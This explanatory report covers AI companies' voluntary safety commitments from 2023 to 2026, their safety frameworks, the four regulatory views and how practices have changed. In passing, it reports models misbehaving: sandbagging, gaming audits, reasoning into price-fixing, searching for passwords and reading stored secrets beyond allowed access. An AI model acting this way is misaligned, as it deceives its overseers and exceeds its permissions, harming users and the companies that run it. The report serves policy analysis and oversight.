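# AI companies' voluntary safety commitments: what has improved and how regulators can check

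## What AI companies have promised on safety, and what it would mean to check

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise that an AI company makes about its own conduct without being legally required to. Most come from frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI whose AI models are among the most capable available. Since 2023 these companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on what the models can do. Many have also promised that in extreme cases they will not build or release a model.

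Governments asked AI companies for the first promises when they had few laws on AI safety. Some laws now exist, and California's builds on a kind of document that companies first wrote voluntarily. Regulators, as well as critics, therefore now have a practical reason to ask whether companies keep their word.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to a common list of commitments. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an early analysis by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, groups eight commitments under safety, security and trust.

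Under safety, the companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means having people attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Their own staff and outside experts would examine biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, a model's ability to copy itself, and social harms such as discrimination. The companies also promised to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

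On security, companies committed to protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model) and to rewarding outsiders who find and report weaknesses. The four commitments on trust are to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do, prioritise research on social risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

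The commitments were narrower than their headings suggest. Those that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than anything on the market in July 2023, when the leading systems included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering substantially the same issues took effect, and the administration called them a first step towards binding obligations. The administration appointed nobody in the text to monitor the companies and set no penalty for breaking a commitment.

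Ee and O'Brien also pointed out that the companies did not state how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could run every test, find something alarming, publish a summary and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The next set of promises addressed that gap, at least on paper. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were the seven White House companies and nine others, including Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 (United Arab Emirates), Zhipu (China) and Elon Musk's xAI.

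The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; copy held by AGORA), each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, check how close its models come to them, and explain how it will keep risk below them. In the extreme, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risk below the thresholds.

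This promise is much stronger than the one made in 2023, but the company still judges its own compliance. It sets the threshold, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and may proceed if it considers the remaining risk low enough. Signatories need only explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in outside checking, so a company that involves nobody can comply by saying so.

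Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen. The other six of the original sixteen were not on METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi.

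### Later instruments

In July 2025 the EU issued its Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose AI models can choose to follow to show they meet the AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the Joint Commitment, a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

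The most recent text is the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held with AI leaders in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, developed them in confidential talks. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

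The ten principles say that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", as quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), and that humans must stay in control of it. They also cover fulfilling work, access to education and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens, according to Constantin's *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Ditchley offers them as values against which companies and governments can judge their choices, not as a system of regulation, and they are so general that an outsider has little to test.

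### What a safety framework contains

Safety frameworks are far more specific, and most of the argument over whether companies have kept their promises is about them. METR, which introduced the idea in 2023, identifies nine common parts and counts how many of the twelve companies include each.

| Part | What the company sets out | Companies, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
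| Weight security | Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a model in service | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
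| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

These figures measure only whether a passage on the subject appears, not how demanding it is. The lowest count, for full elicitation, still matters because every threshold depends on it. A company that tests its model half-heartedly will tend to find it well below the threshold.

Developers usually define thresholds by capability because they can measure what a model can do more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. The most common thresholds concern a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to automate AI research.

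A threshold from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the parts fit together. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI promises to then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

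OpenAI applied this threshold in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold, reported that it had delayed parts of development and release, and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later but limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Fried reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026).

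The threshold clearly had some effect, but it is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule exactly. An outsider would need to know when the company had specified its Critical-standard safeguards and what development it did before then.

### Promise, document, practice and outcome

Public discussion of these commitments often conflates a promise, a document showing that a process exists, a practice that staff carry out, and a reduction in risk. Each requires different evidence. One example is the claim "we test models before release."

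Anyone can establish what a company promised by finding the text and the signature, but they need to read the wording carefully. The 2023 promise to red-team covered only major public releases of models more powerful than the most advanced ones at the time, so a company could skip a less powerful model, or one it used only internally, without breaking the promise.

Evidence of a process would be a framework or internal procedure that lists the tests, sets their timing and makes someone responsible for them. Outsiders can read what the company publishes, and the scorecards that rate companies rely mainly on this material. A good document shows that someone designed a process, but staff may still skip it when a launch is late.

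Most records of what companies do in practice are private. A checker would want dated results from before the release decision and proof that the people who decided had seen them. The checker would also want to know which exact version of the model staff tested, what tools and time they gave it, and whether safeguards were on. The version matters because, as Ee and O'Brien observed, outside experts may test an early model that changes in later training. A model may also perform differently in a test from how it performs in real conditions. OpenAI's framework lists this behaviour, called "sandbagging", as a subject for research.

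AI companies' practice can fall short of their promises. At the Bletchley summit of November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British government's AI safety institute access for this testing, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

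A reduction in risk is the hardest of the four to show. Testing makes a model safer only if someone acts on the result and the action works. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are evidence that tests influenced a decision. Showing that the restrictions lowered the risk would also require knowing how well they hold against determined attackers and what those attackers could have done with other tools.

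A clean record is limited evidence of safety because the harms in question are rare. OpenAI's framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a company has released ten models without a catastrophe, and each release carried the same independent risk. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that record is compatible with a risk as high as about one in four per release.

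Claims about severe risk must therefore rest largely on argument. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write "safety cases", structured arguments from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls such cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as in those fields.

### Who could do the checking

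An AI company is in the best position to check whether it has kept its safety commitments. It has the model and the logs, it employs the staff who ran the tests, and its managers can demand access to any of them. It also has the most to gain from a favourable finding.

An outside assessor, paid or unpaid, sees what the company agrees to show. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to models and free use of them. In November 2026 OpenAI described a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for scope, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Much of an assessment's value depends on terms like these. An assessor can hold a company to the agreement it signed, and can withdraw or publish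 where the agreement allows, but it cannot demand more than the agreement provides.

A government testing institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, has public standing and no commercial stake in the results, but its position is weak because it also needs companies' agreement to test their models. When it lacked access in early 2024, it could only ask again, and the companies risked little beyond embarrassment.

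Only a regulator has legal power to demand information or impose consequences, and only within the limits of its statute. California's law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a developer that doesn't follow its framework can be breaking the law. But the developer still describes its own thresholds, and a regulator that obtains the test records needs people who can interpret them. Such people are scarce enough that the same organisations work with both companies and regulators. METR, for example, depends on companies for access to their models and also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.

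## Four views of what voluntary commitments are worth

Supporters and critics of the frontier developers mostly agree that these companies should test their models for dangerous abilities and protect the public from them. They disagree about how much a company's promise to do so is worth and what governments should add to it. Four views account for most of the debate, and they differ on who should write the rules, who should check that companies follow them, and what should happen to a company that doesn't.

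| View | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Each company | The company and an auditor it works with | Damage to its reputation, and lawsuits under existing law |
| Co-regulation | Companies at first, then lawmakers who build on the companies' rules | A public body, using what companies must disclose | Legal penalties, added in stages |
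| Verification | Companies, experts or governments, so long as the rules are clear enough to check | Independent auditors with access to non-public information | Lost customers, costlier insurance and, in some proposals, fines |
| Binding standards | A body independent of the companies, under government authority | Independent auditors or a regulator | Penalties large enough to deter |

### Self-regulation

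People who favour self-regulation think company commitments are the best tool for now. President Trump endorsed this view at the White House in September 2026, when he signed the Joint Commitment with company leaders. Rugaber and colleagues quote him as telling reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the administration announced no means of enforcing it.

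The argument for self-regulation starts from the fact that a developer's staff trained the model and have seen how it fails, while an official would have to learn all this from them. Trump told reporters that the models are very complex and that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them. Critics of self-regulation concede some of this. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, wants binding standards, but its writer Gallagher grants in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that there was "a reasonable case for letting the AI companies lead", since they understood their systems best.

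A legislature may also need years to pass a law, and by then companies may build and test models differently. At the White House event, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the ideas for legislation in an earlier House report on AI. A September 2026 Semafor newsletter made the stronger claim that AI laws go out of date almost immediately, even when legislators pass them quickly.

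Supporters also want companies to be free to experiment. Nobody yet knows the best way to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon or would deceive the people running it. If companies can choose and change their methods, they can try several at once and copy those that work. A law that required one method could end the comparison too early. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord is an attempt to balance regulation with the latitude needed for innovation, both in safety and security and in what models can do.

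The view also depends on companies having a reason to keep their word. Trump said that companies "understand that they have to self-police". A company whose model causes serious harm can lose customers, and existing law still applies to it. Duball reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class action over the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lawsuits are a weaker safeguard against the largest harms, because they usually come after the damage and a catastrophe could cost more than any company is able to pay.

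The executives who signed the accord did not present it as a complete answer. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI had "very real risks" and that people were still discussing the mechanism for dealing with them.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports self-regulation with reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, its policy analyst Londoño (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In the Washington Examiner, Londoño warned against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology" before people fully understand its benefits.

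Londoño was much more critical of an earlier White House plan to test new models by agreement with companies, after reports that the government would not publish the plan. The Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026), a news release from August, quotes Londoño asking how the public would know that the models had no major flaws, and whether people harmed by a model could sue if the company had made a false safety claim and the government had still approved the model. These objections fit the self-regulation view well, because reputation can discipline companies only if the public can find out what they did.

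The argument that laws age quickly supports keeping technical detail out of legislation, but not the broader conclusions some people draw from it. A law can require companies to follow their own published plans, and that duty doesn't become obsolete when testing methods change. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) leaves the detail to companies in this way. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

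Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy at the White House, takes roughly this position. In Gallagher's summary, Ball sees SB 53's lack of prescribed methods as arguably a strength, because AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and technologists should take the lead. But Ball does not oppose legislation as such. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on frontier AI cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses.

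### Co-regulation

The lawmakers behind SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, treat voluntary commitments as a first stage. Companies try out safety practices, then lawmakers learn from them and make the useful ones compulsory.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, set out an early form of this argument in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). "Responsible scaling policy" (RSP) is Anthropic's name for its safety framework, though people often use the term for other companies' frameworks too. Christiano thought that even early policies like Anthropic's reduced risk, because they made protective measures urgent and made a pause more likely if those measures were not ready in time.

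Christiano nevertheless denied that such policies could replace regulation, because some companies would probably never adopt one and those that did would probably lack adequate oversight. Christiano also thought the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to offer voluntarily. The public would have reason to do so even if every company kept its promises, because companies weigh their own gains and losses when deciding how much risk to accept, and much of the danger falls on other people.

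California's experience shows why lawmakers might start from what companies already do. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made large AI companies liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. He then asked a group of experts for advice, which they published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the experts' recommendations mostly resembled the vetoed policies but contained no serious discussion of liability. The legislature passed the narrower SB 53 in 2025.

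Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, presented SB 53 as giving existing promises legal force. *What They Are Saying*, a 2025 press release from his office, says that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. It describes the experts' approach as "trust, but verify".

The level playing field matters because safety work takes money and time. A company that tests for an extra month gives its rivals a month's advantage, unless the law makes them test too. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly for this reason. According to Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, the company said the bill would formalise what it and other developers already did. It added that companies might otherwise have incentives to put growth ahead of safety and openness.

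A modest law can also produce the information needed for a better one. SB 53 requires companies to publish their plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, said in Wiener's press release that the bill would help provide the evidence for informed policy decisions. On this argument, the first version of the law does not have to set the right safety standard, as long as it helps lawmakers find one.

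The European Union reached a similar arrangement in the opposite order. It passed the binding AI Act first, then issued the voluntary Code of Practice as a way for companies to satisfy the European Commission's AI Office. Wiener's office points out that companies in Europe disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while California's disclosures are less detailed but public.

The state lawmakers still see a use for new voluntary promises. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 2026) called on frontier developers to negotiate a shared framework for pacing AI development, which third parties could verify. The five signatories sponsored the California, New York and Illinois laws. They asked for the framework because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond,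 but they stressed that it should not replace government action.

Critics attack co-regulation from two sides. An analyst for a technology industry group, quoted by Semafor, complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". People who want stronger rules also object that a company can publish the required document without making its models any safer, and they worry that lawmakers who start from companies' own frameworks will consider only rules that companies find comfortable. Gallagher says legislators designed the laws this way because they could pass nothing without working with the industry's existing approach. That may explain why the laws are weak, but it also suggests that the alternative at the time was no law.

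### Verification

People who hold the verification view conclude that independent checking is the most important thing to add to voluntary commitments. A careful company and a careless one can publish the same promise, and if outsiders can't tell them apart, the promise gives customers, competitors and the public little reason to trust either. The careful company also gets little credit for the extra money it spends.

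Miles Brundage, a former senior adviser at OpenAI, leads the best-known effort to do this. He co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit that aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that companies should not "check their own homework on safety and security". Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, has likewise said that companies should not be allowed to grade their own homework, according to Gallagher.

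Their objection applies even if companies are honest. Safety tests involve many judgements, such as how hard to push a model and whether a borderline result counts as dangerous. A team that wants to release its model on time may make each of these judgements in favour of release.

Publishing more information solves only part of the problem, because some details would reveal trade secrets or help an attacker, and many readers could not interpret the rest. AVERI therefore wants auditors to examine non-public information securely and then publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do. The auditors would check what a company says about safety and security. They would also compare its systems and practices with an outside standard, because a company can describe a poor practice truthfully.

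Audits could also ease competitive pressure between companies. Brundage argues that rivals in an AI race need to trust one another to follow common standards, so that nobody gets ahead by cutting corners. A company that suspects its competitors of skipping tests has a reason to skip its own, and audits could remove that reason by providing reliable evidence that the competitors are testing properly.

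Brundage believes that people can agree on auditing even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Whole industries grew up to make electricity and the internet safe, and he argues that AI deserves at least the same attention if it is a normal technology like them. If it is more dangerous, the case for outside scrutiny is stronger.

To illustrate the point, Brundage asked several AI systems to score technologies by how much outside scrutiny they receive. AI scored far below technologies that could kill far fewer people in a single incident. Scrutiny of a technology usually rose sharply after a deadly accident or slowly over decades, although scrutiny of AI has grown quickly in recent years. Brundage warns readers not to take the details too seriously, and chatbot-generated scores are weak evidence, but the argument from electricity and the internet does not depend on them.

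Supporters of auditing don't want to rely on companies volunteering for it. Brundage suggests that insurers could consider audits when setting prices, business customers could ask for them before buying, and investors could examine safety before investing. Governments could require audits of the AI they buy for fields such as health and defence, and legally protect auditors who report unwelcome findings.

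Auditors need supervision as well. Brundage worries about firms that produce large numbers of poor audits to meet deadlines and make a profit. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, including Enron's, the United States created a nonprofit board to inspect financial auditors. Brundage would like an equivalent for AI that could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

AI audits face considerable practical difficulties. One is what Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, call the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose vehicles detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. An AI audit has to withstand similar deception. In the same conversation, Brundage described a scale of assurance levels, from basic transparency to checks strong enough to support an international treaty.

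Money is another difficulty. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack used $400,000 worth of AI processing, according to the Semafor newsletter, and OpenAI paid for it. A frontier developer can easily afford that, but a nonprofit or a state agency might not be able to. An investigator who depends on the investigated company for money is also less independent. AVERI has a milder version of this problem. No single donor provides most of its funding, but some comes from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, and five AI companies have offered it free use of their models.

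A promise the public cannot check is probably still worth something. Employees can see whether their company is keeping it, and some will speak up. Courts may also be able to make a company hand over its records in a lawsuit. But these checks are irregular and often come late, so they do little to help a customer decide whether to trust a model today.

### Binding standards

Advocates of binding standards think the main problem is that companies write their own rules, which they will weaken under competitive pressure. They believe only minimum standards set by law, with penalties, will change what companies do.

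On this view, a company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers, staff and investors to competitors that don't. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, as saying that the original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding that they had those capabilities could force a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its core commitment to pause. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

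Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher recounts, they expected this even of a company whose founders cared about safety, because training a frontier model costs billions of dollars and the investors and computing companies that pay for it will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. A company that keeps such promises anyway loses the resources it needs to stay at the frontier.

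This is a strong prediction, but its reasoning allows for some exceptions. Investors sometimes accept lower profits to avoid a scandal or a lawsuit. Dropping a promise can also be expensive if employees resign or customers lose trust. Competition does make it harder to keep a promise that reduces profits, but how often companies actually drop such promises is an empirical question.

The pressure does more damage when companies also define what counts as safe. A company in difficulty can break its rule, reinterpret it or rewrite it, and rewriting may attract the least criticism because the company then complies with the new version. Gallagher argues that rules companies write for themselves "will converge on the weakest rules".

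For the same reason, Gallagher thinks auditing alone is not enough. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. Gallagher believes an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the thinner document, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. The audit would be accurate, but the public would learn very little about safety from it.

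A simple example shows how checking can work without penalties. Suppose two companies each choose between a careful release and a rushed one. Each gains 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gains 2 and the careful company gains nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is careful. Being careful then brings an average gain of 3*p*, and rushing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1. Being careful is better whenever *p* is above one half. An audit may therefore be enough, because a company that knows its rival is careful will want to be careful too.

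Now suppose that a company can win most of the market by rushing alone, for a gain of 4 instead of 2. The average gain from rushing becomes 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always higher than the 3*p* from being careful. Each company will therefore rush even if it knows the other is being careful. A penalty can change this only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all rushed releases, the penalty must be greater than 2.

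Brundage's argument about trust between rivals fits the first case, and Gallagher's account of competition fits the second. The second case also shows why advocates of binding standards need auditors, since a penalty will not deter companies that expect to escape it, and why they care about the size of fines. Gallagher notes that SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, while OpenAI is valued at $730 billion.

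Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that the only way to reduce AI's harms to Americans was through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a fundamental change in the race between developers. Pascal emphasizes that the public bears the harm from developers' unsafe decisions. Liability would make the companies pay for some of that harm, giving them a financial reason to be careful even where no regulator had written a specific rule.

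In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls for mandatory, enforceable national standards, with a government authority having the final say over them. ARI accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but insists that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI objects that California's law would not require a company to reduce a substantial risk of catastrophe that it discovered in a model already in use.

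The hardest question for this view is who could write good standards. Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical details, and looks to accounting for a solution. In the United States, an expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules under a federal regulator's oversight. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government would decide what results it wanted and government-licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

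No such institution exists for frontier AI, and accounting may be an easier case. Accountants had long experience of company fraud and failure when they wrote their rules, while AI experts still disagree about how to measure the dangers. A weak standard could also do harm if companies treated the legal minimum as enough.

### Where the views overlap

Many proposals combine several of these views. The Joint Commitment is a self-regulation agreement, but it provides for external auditors and says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The state lawmakers' proposal for pacing AI development also combines a voluntary agreement with independent verification and later legislation.

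Some individuals are equally hard to assign to one view. Ball defends rules that do not prescribe methods, supports laws aimed at large developers and advises AVERI. Hadfield also advises AVERI, and Gallagher uses Hadfield's work to argue for binding standards. Brundage wants a board that supervises auditors and could impose fines, but thinks that requiring government approval before a model's release will "rarely if ever be the right approach". AVERI wants auditors to assess whole organisations, not only individual models, which fits with Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate developers as companies.

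Other writers take a middle position. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Joint Commitment will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* accepts that technology changes faster than legislation but distinguishes real industry self-regulation from optional review.

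A 2026 article in Lawfare suggests copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. AI companies would write rules that bind all of them, and the government could approve or change those rules. This would keep the industry's expertise, which supporters of self-regulation value, while denying companies the final say, as advocates of binding standards want. The article adds that 80 per cent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows.

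Since so many people favour some mixture, much of the practical disagreement is about timing. People who expect companies to behave well for the next few years can wait for better standards, while those who expect companies to break their promises the first time they are seriously tested will want legal limits soon, even imperfect ones.

### The questions that divide them

Four questions of fact separate the views, and the answers would strengthen some and weaken others.

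1. Has practice improved since companies began to make these promises? If companies now test more thoroughly and protect their models better, the case for self-regulation and co-regulation is stronger, provided that the promises helped to cause the change. Companies might have improved anyway, to satisfy customers or prevent theft.

2. Do promises hold when they become costly? A company that delays a profitable model because of its own rules is evidence against Hermle and Leicht's prediction. Repeated cases of companies weakening or ignoring their rules under pressure would support it, and would favour binding standards.

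3. Can outsiders check what companies say? The verification view depends on a yes, at a price that someone other than the company can pay. A no would also cause trouble for binding standards, because a regulator cannot penalise a breach that it cannot detect.

4. Do promises help or hinder law? Supporters of co-regulation expect companies' commitments to give legislators practical experience and a text to build on. Their critics fear that the same commitments persuade legislators to wait, or lead them to adopt rules that suit the companies.

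## How companies' safety practices have changed since 2023

Frontier developers do much more safety work now than in July 2023, when seven companies agreed to the White House commitments. However, the evidence for some practices is only a document, while for others it is a record of activity, and for a few it is a measured result.

| Practice | Main change since July 2023 | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
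| Safety frameworks | Twelve companies had published one by December 2025 | Document |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | More tests, and harder ones | Activity, with measured scores |
| Testing by outsiders before release | Months of access for specialist testers | Activity |
| Reports published with models | Accounts of misbehaviour as well as ability | Document |
| Safeguards against misuse | Automatic filters and teams that look for abusers | Activity, with a few measured results |
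| Security of model weights | Tighter access inside the company | Document and activity |
| Whistleblower channels | Written policies at some companies | Document |
| Control of models used inside the company | Isolation, monitoring and a fast way to stop a model | Activity, with a few measured results |

### Frameworks, tests and reports

The first safety framework appeared in September 2023. A month later OpenAI was still developing its own, according to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), a summary of what the company told the British government before the Bletchley summit. METR compared three frameworks in August 2024 and twelve in December 2025. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also gives a figure of twelve, but for companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

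Some frameworks also cover more than they used to. Google DeepMind has added sections to its framework on manipulation, on models that act against their developers' intentions, and on models used inside the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, and its report uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

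Voluntary promises don't account for all of this growth. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The Future of Life Institute also observed that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

Tests for dangerous abilities have changed more visibly. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's cybersecurity tests began in February 2025 with 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic has since added tests of whether a model can find previously unknown flaws in software. OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that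 none of its models had answered correctly until July 2026.

These scores measure how dangerous a model could be, not how well the company has protected the public from it. Coverage also varies by company. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no data from xAI on whether its models could automate AI research, one of the most common subjects of safety frameworks.

Most of the evidence on outside testing shows only that the testing took place. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries spent several months trying successive versions, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. That is a serious effort, but the number of testers does not show how many of their findings changed the model. OpenAI now arranges third-party tests of its most capable models before release.

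The reports that companies publish with their models, usually called system cards, have become more candid. One from Anthropic described its model Claude Fable 5 reasoning its way into price-fixing during a business simulation, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Another described a model searching a computer for users' passwords and keys. But Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not shown how badly Claude Mythos 5 would behave in a test that accidentally gave it internet access.

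### Misuse, security and whistleblowing

Companies now use automatic filters, called classifiers, to block dangerous requests, and employ teams to look for people who get past them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. These cases show that Anthropic's team is active, but not how many operations it missed.

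A better measure would be the share of attacks that get through a safeguard, or the hours a skilled attacker needs to defeat it. Anthropic took a related measurement when it checked its safeguards against three incidents from its own tests. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and a separate system that blocks dangerous actions in the company's coding tool would have blocked two. Three cases are very few, and in all of them a model went too far while doing its task. A person who deliberately disguises a request may be harder to stop.

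Most frameworks promise to protect model weights from theft, and there is some evidence that companies act on this. After the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI isolated the weights of the research model chiefly responsible and tightened access to others. In that incident, OpenAI's own models gained the kind of access that weight security is meant to deny intruders. They read 956 stored secrets on its internal systems, including credentials from a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

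The evidence is weakest for whistleblower channels. Several companies have written policies, but a policy does little if employees are afraid to use it. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute found no clear channel at Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company make an incident public, and the internal Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. This may bring more problems to light, but it doesn't protect an employee who wants to take a concern outside the company. To judge whether these channels work, outsiders would need to know how many people used them and what happened to those people afterwards.

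### The test incidents of summer 2026

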